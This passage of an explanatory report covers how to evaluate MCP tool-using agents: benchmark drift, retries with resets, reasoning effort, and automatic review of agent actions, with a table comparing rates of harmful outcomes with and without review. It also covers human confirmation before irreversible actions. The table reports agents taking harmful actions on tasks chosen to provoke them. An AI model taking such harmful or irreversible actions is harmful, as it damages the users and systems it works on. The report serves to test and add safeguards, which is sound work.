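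Changes to a service can make a test invalid without anyone noticing. MCP-AgentBench's reference answers to time-sensitive questions were correct when recorded, but a judge that uses them later may fail an up-to-date answer. MCP-Atlas fixes the version of each server and loads fixed data into databases and files, but outside services can still change, and Bandi and colleagues warn that some tasks may become impossible or trivially easy. A team that repeats its tests every month should first run a known correct solution to find out whether a lower score comes from the model or the service.

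### Which safeguards have evidence

Retrying can help considerably if something reliably detects failures. On MCPMark, a perfect check and a full reset after each failure would let GPT-5 complete 68.5 percent of tasks within four attempts, up from 52.6 percent with one attempt. Error messages alone would not be enough, because more than 80 percent of GPT-5's failures at high reasoning effort were runs that ended normally but left the wrong end state. The reset is also essential because a second attempt may repeat steps that the first one completed.

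Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its single-run score from 27 to 50 percent on GitHub tasks, but its score on PostgreSQL tasks stayed at about 73 percent. The shop should therefore test whether the extra effort improves results on its own tasks before paying for it.

The evidence for validation is still Sohail and Haider's small test, which switched off several safeguards at once. Bandi and colleagues recommend checking the final answer against the collected tool results and having the agent stop only when it has covered every part of the request. Both address common failures in MCP-Atlas, but the researchers tested neither.

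The evidence for automatic review of an agent's actions is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an internal test of computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke harmful mistakes. The table shows the rate of bad outcomes.

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The review prevented about four fifths of the bad outcomes with the older model but only a quarter with the newer one, which made far fewer mistakes without it. Such mistakes happen less often in normal work than in tasks chosen to cause trouble. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks can interrupt legitimate tasks but does not report how often this review did. The agents operated a computer, so the results may differ for tools called through MCP.

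Asking a person to confirm an irreversible action is sensible, but MCP-Atlas, MCPMark and MCP-AgentBench do not measure the effect of asking, because they give the agent one request and then let it work alone. Schlapbach proposes that tool schemas mark actions that make permanent changes, so that the scaffolding can ask for confirmation before running them. Leaving the model to decide when to ask is riskier. On HiL-Bench, a Scale Labs test of whether agents notice missing information and ask about it, the best model scored 79.7 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 percent.

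Even if the shop's manager approves every reminder, a retry can send the warehouse a duplicate. The server can prevent this by giving each reminder a unique number and never sending two reminders with the same number. In some of the repeated runs, the team can test this by making the email server time out after it sends a reminder, then counting how many reminders reach the warehouse.
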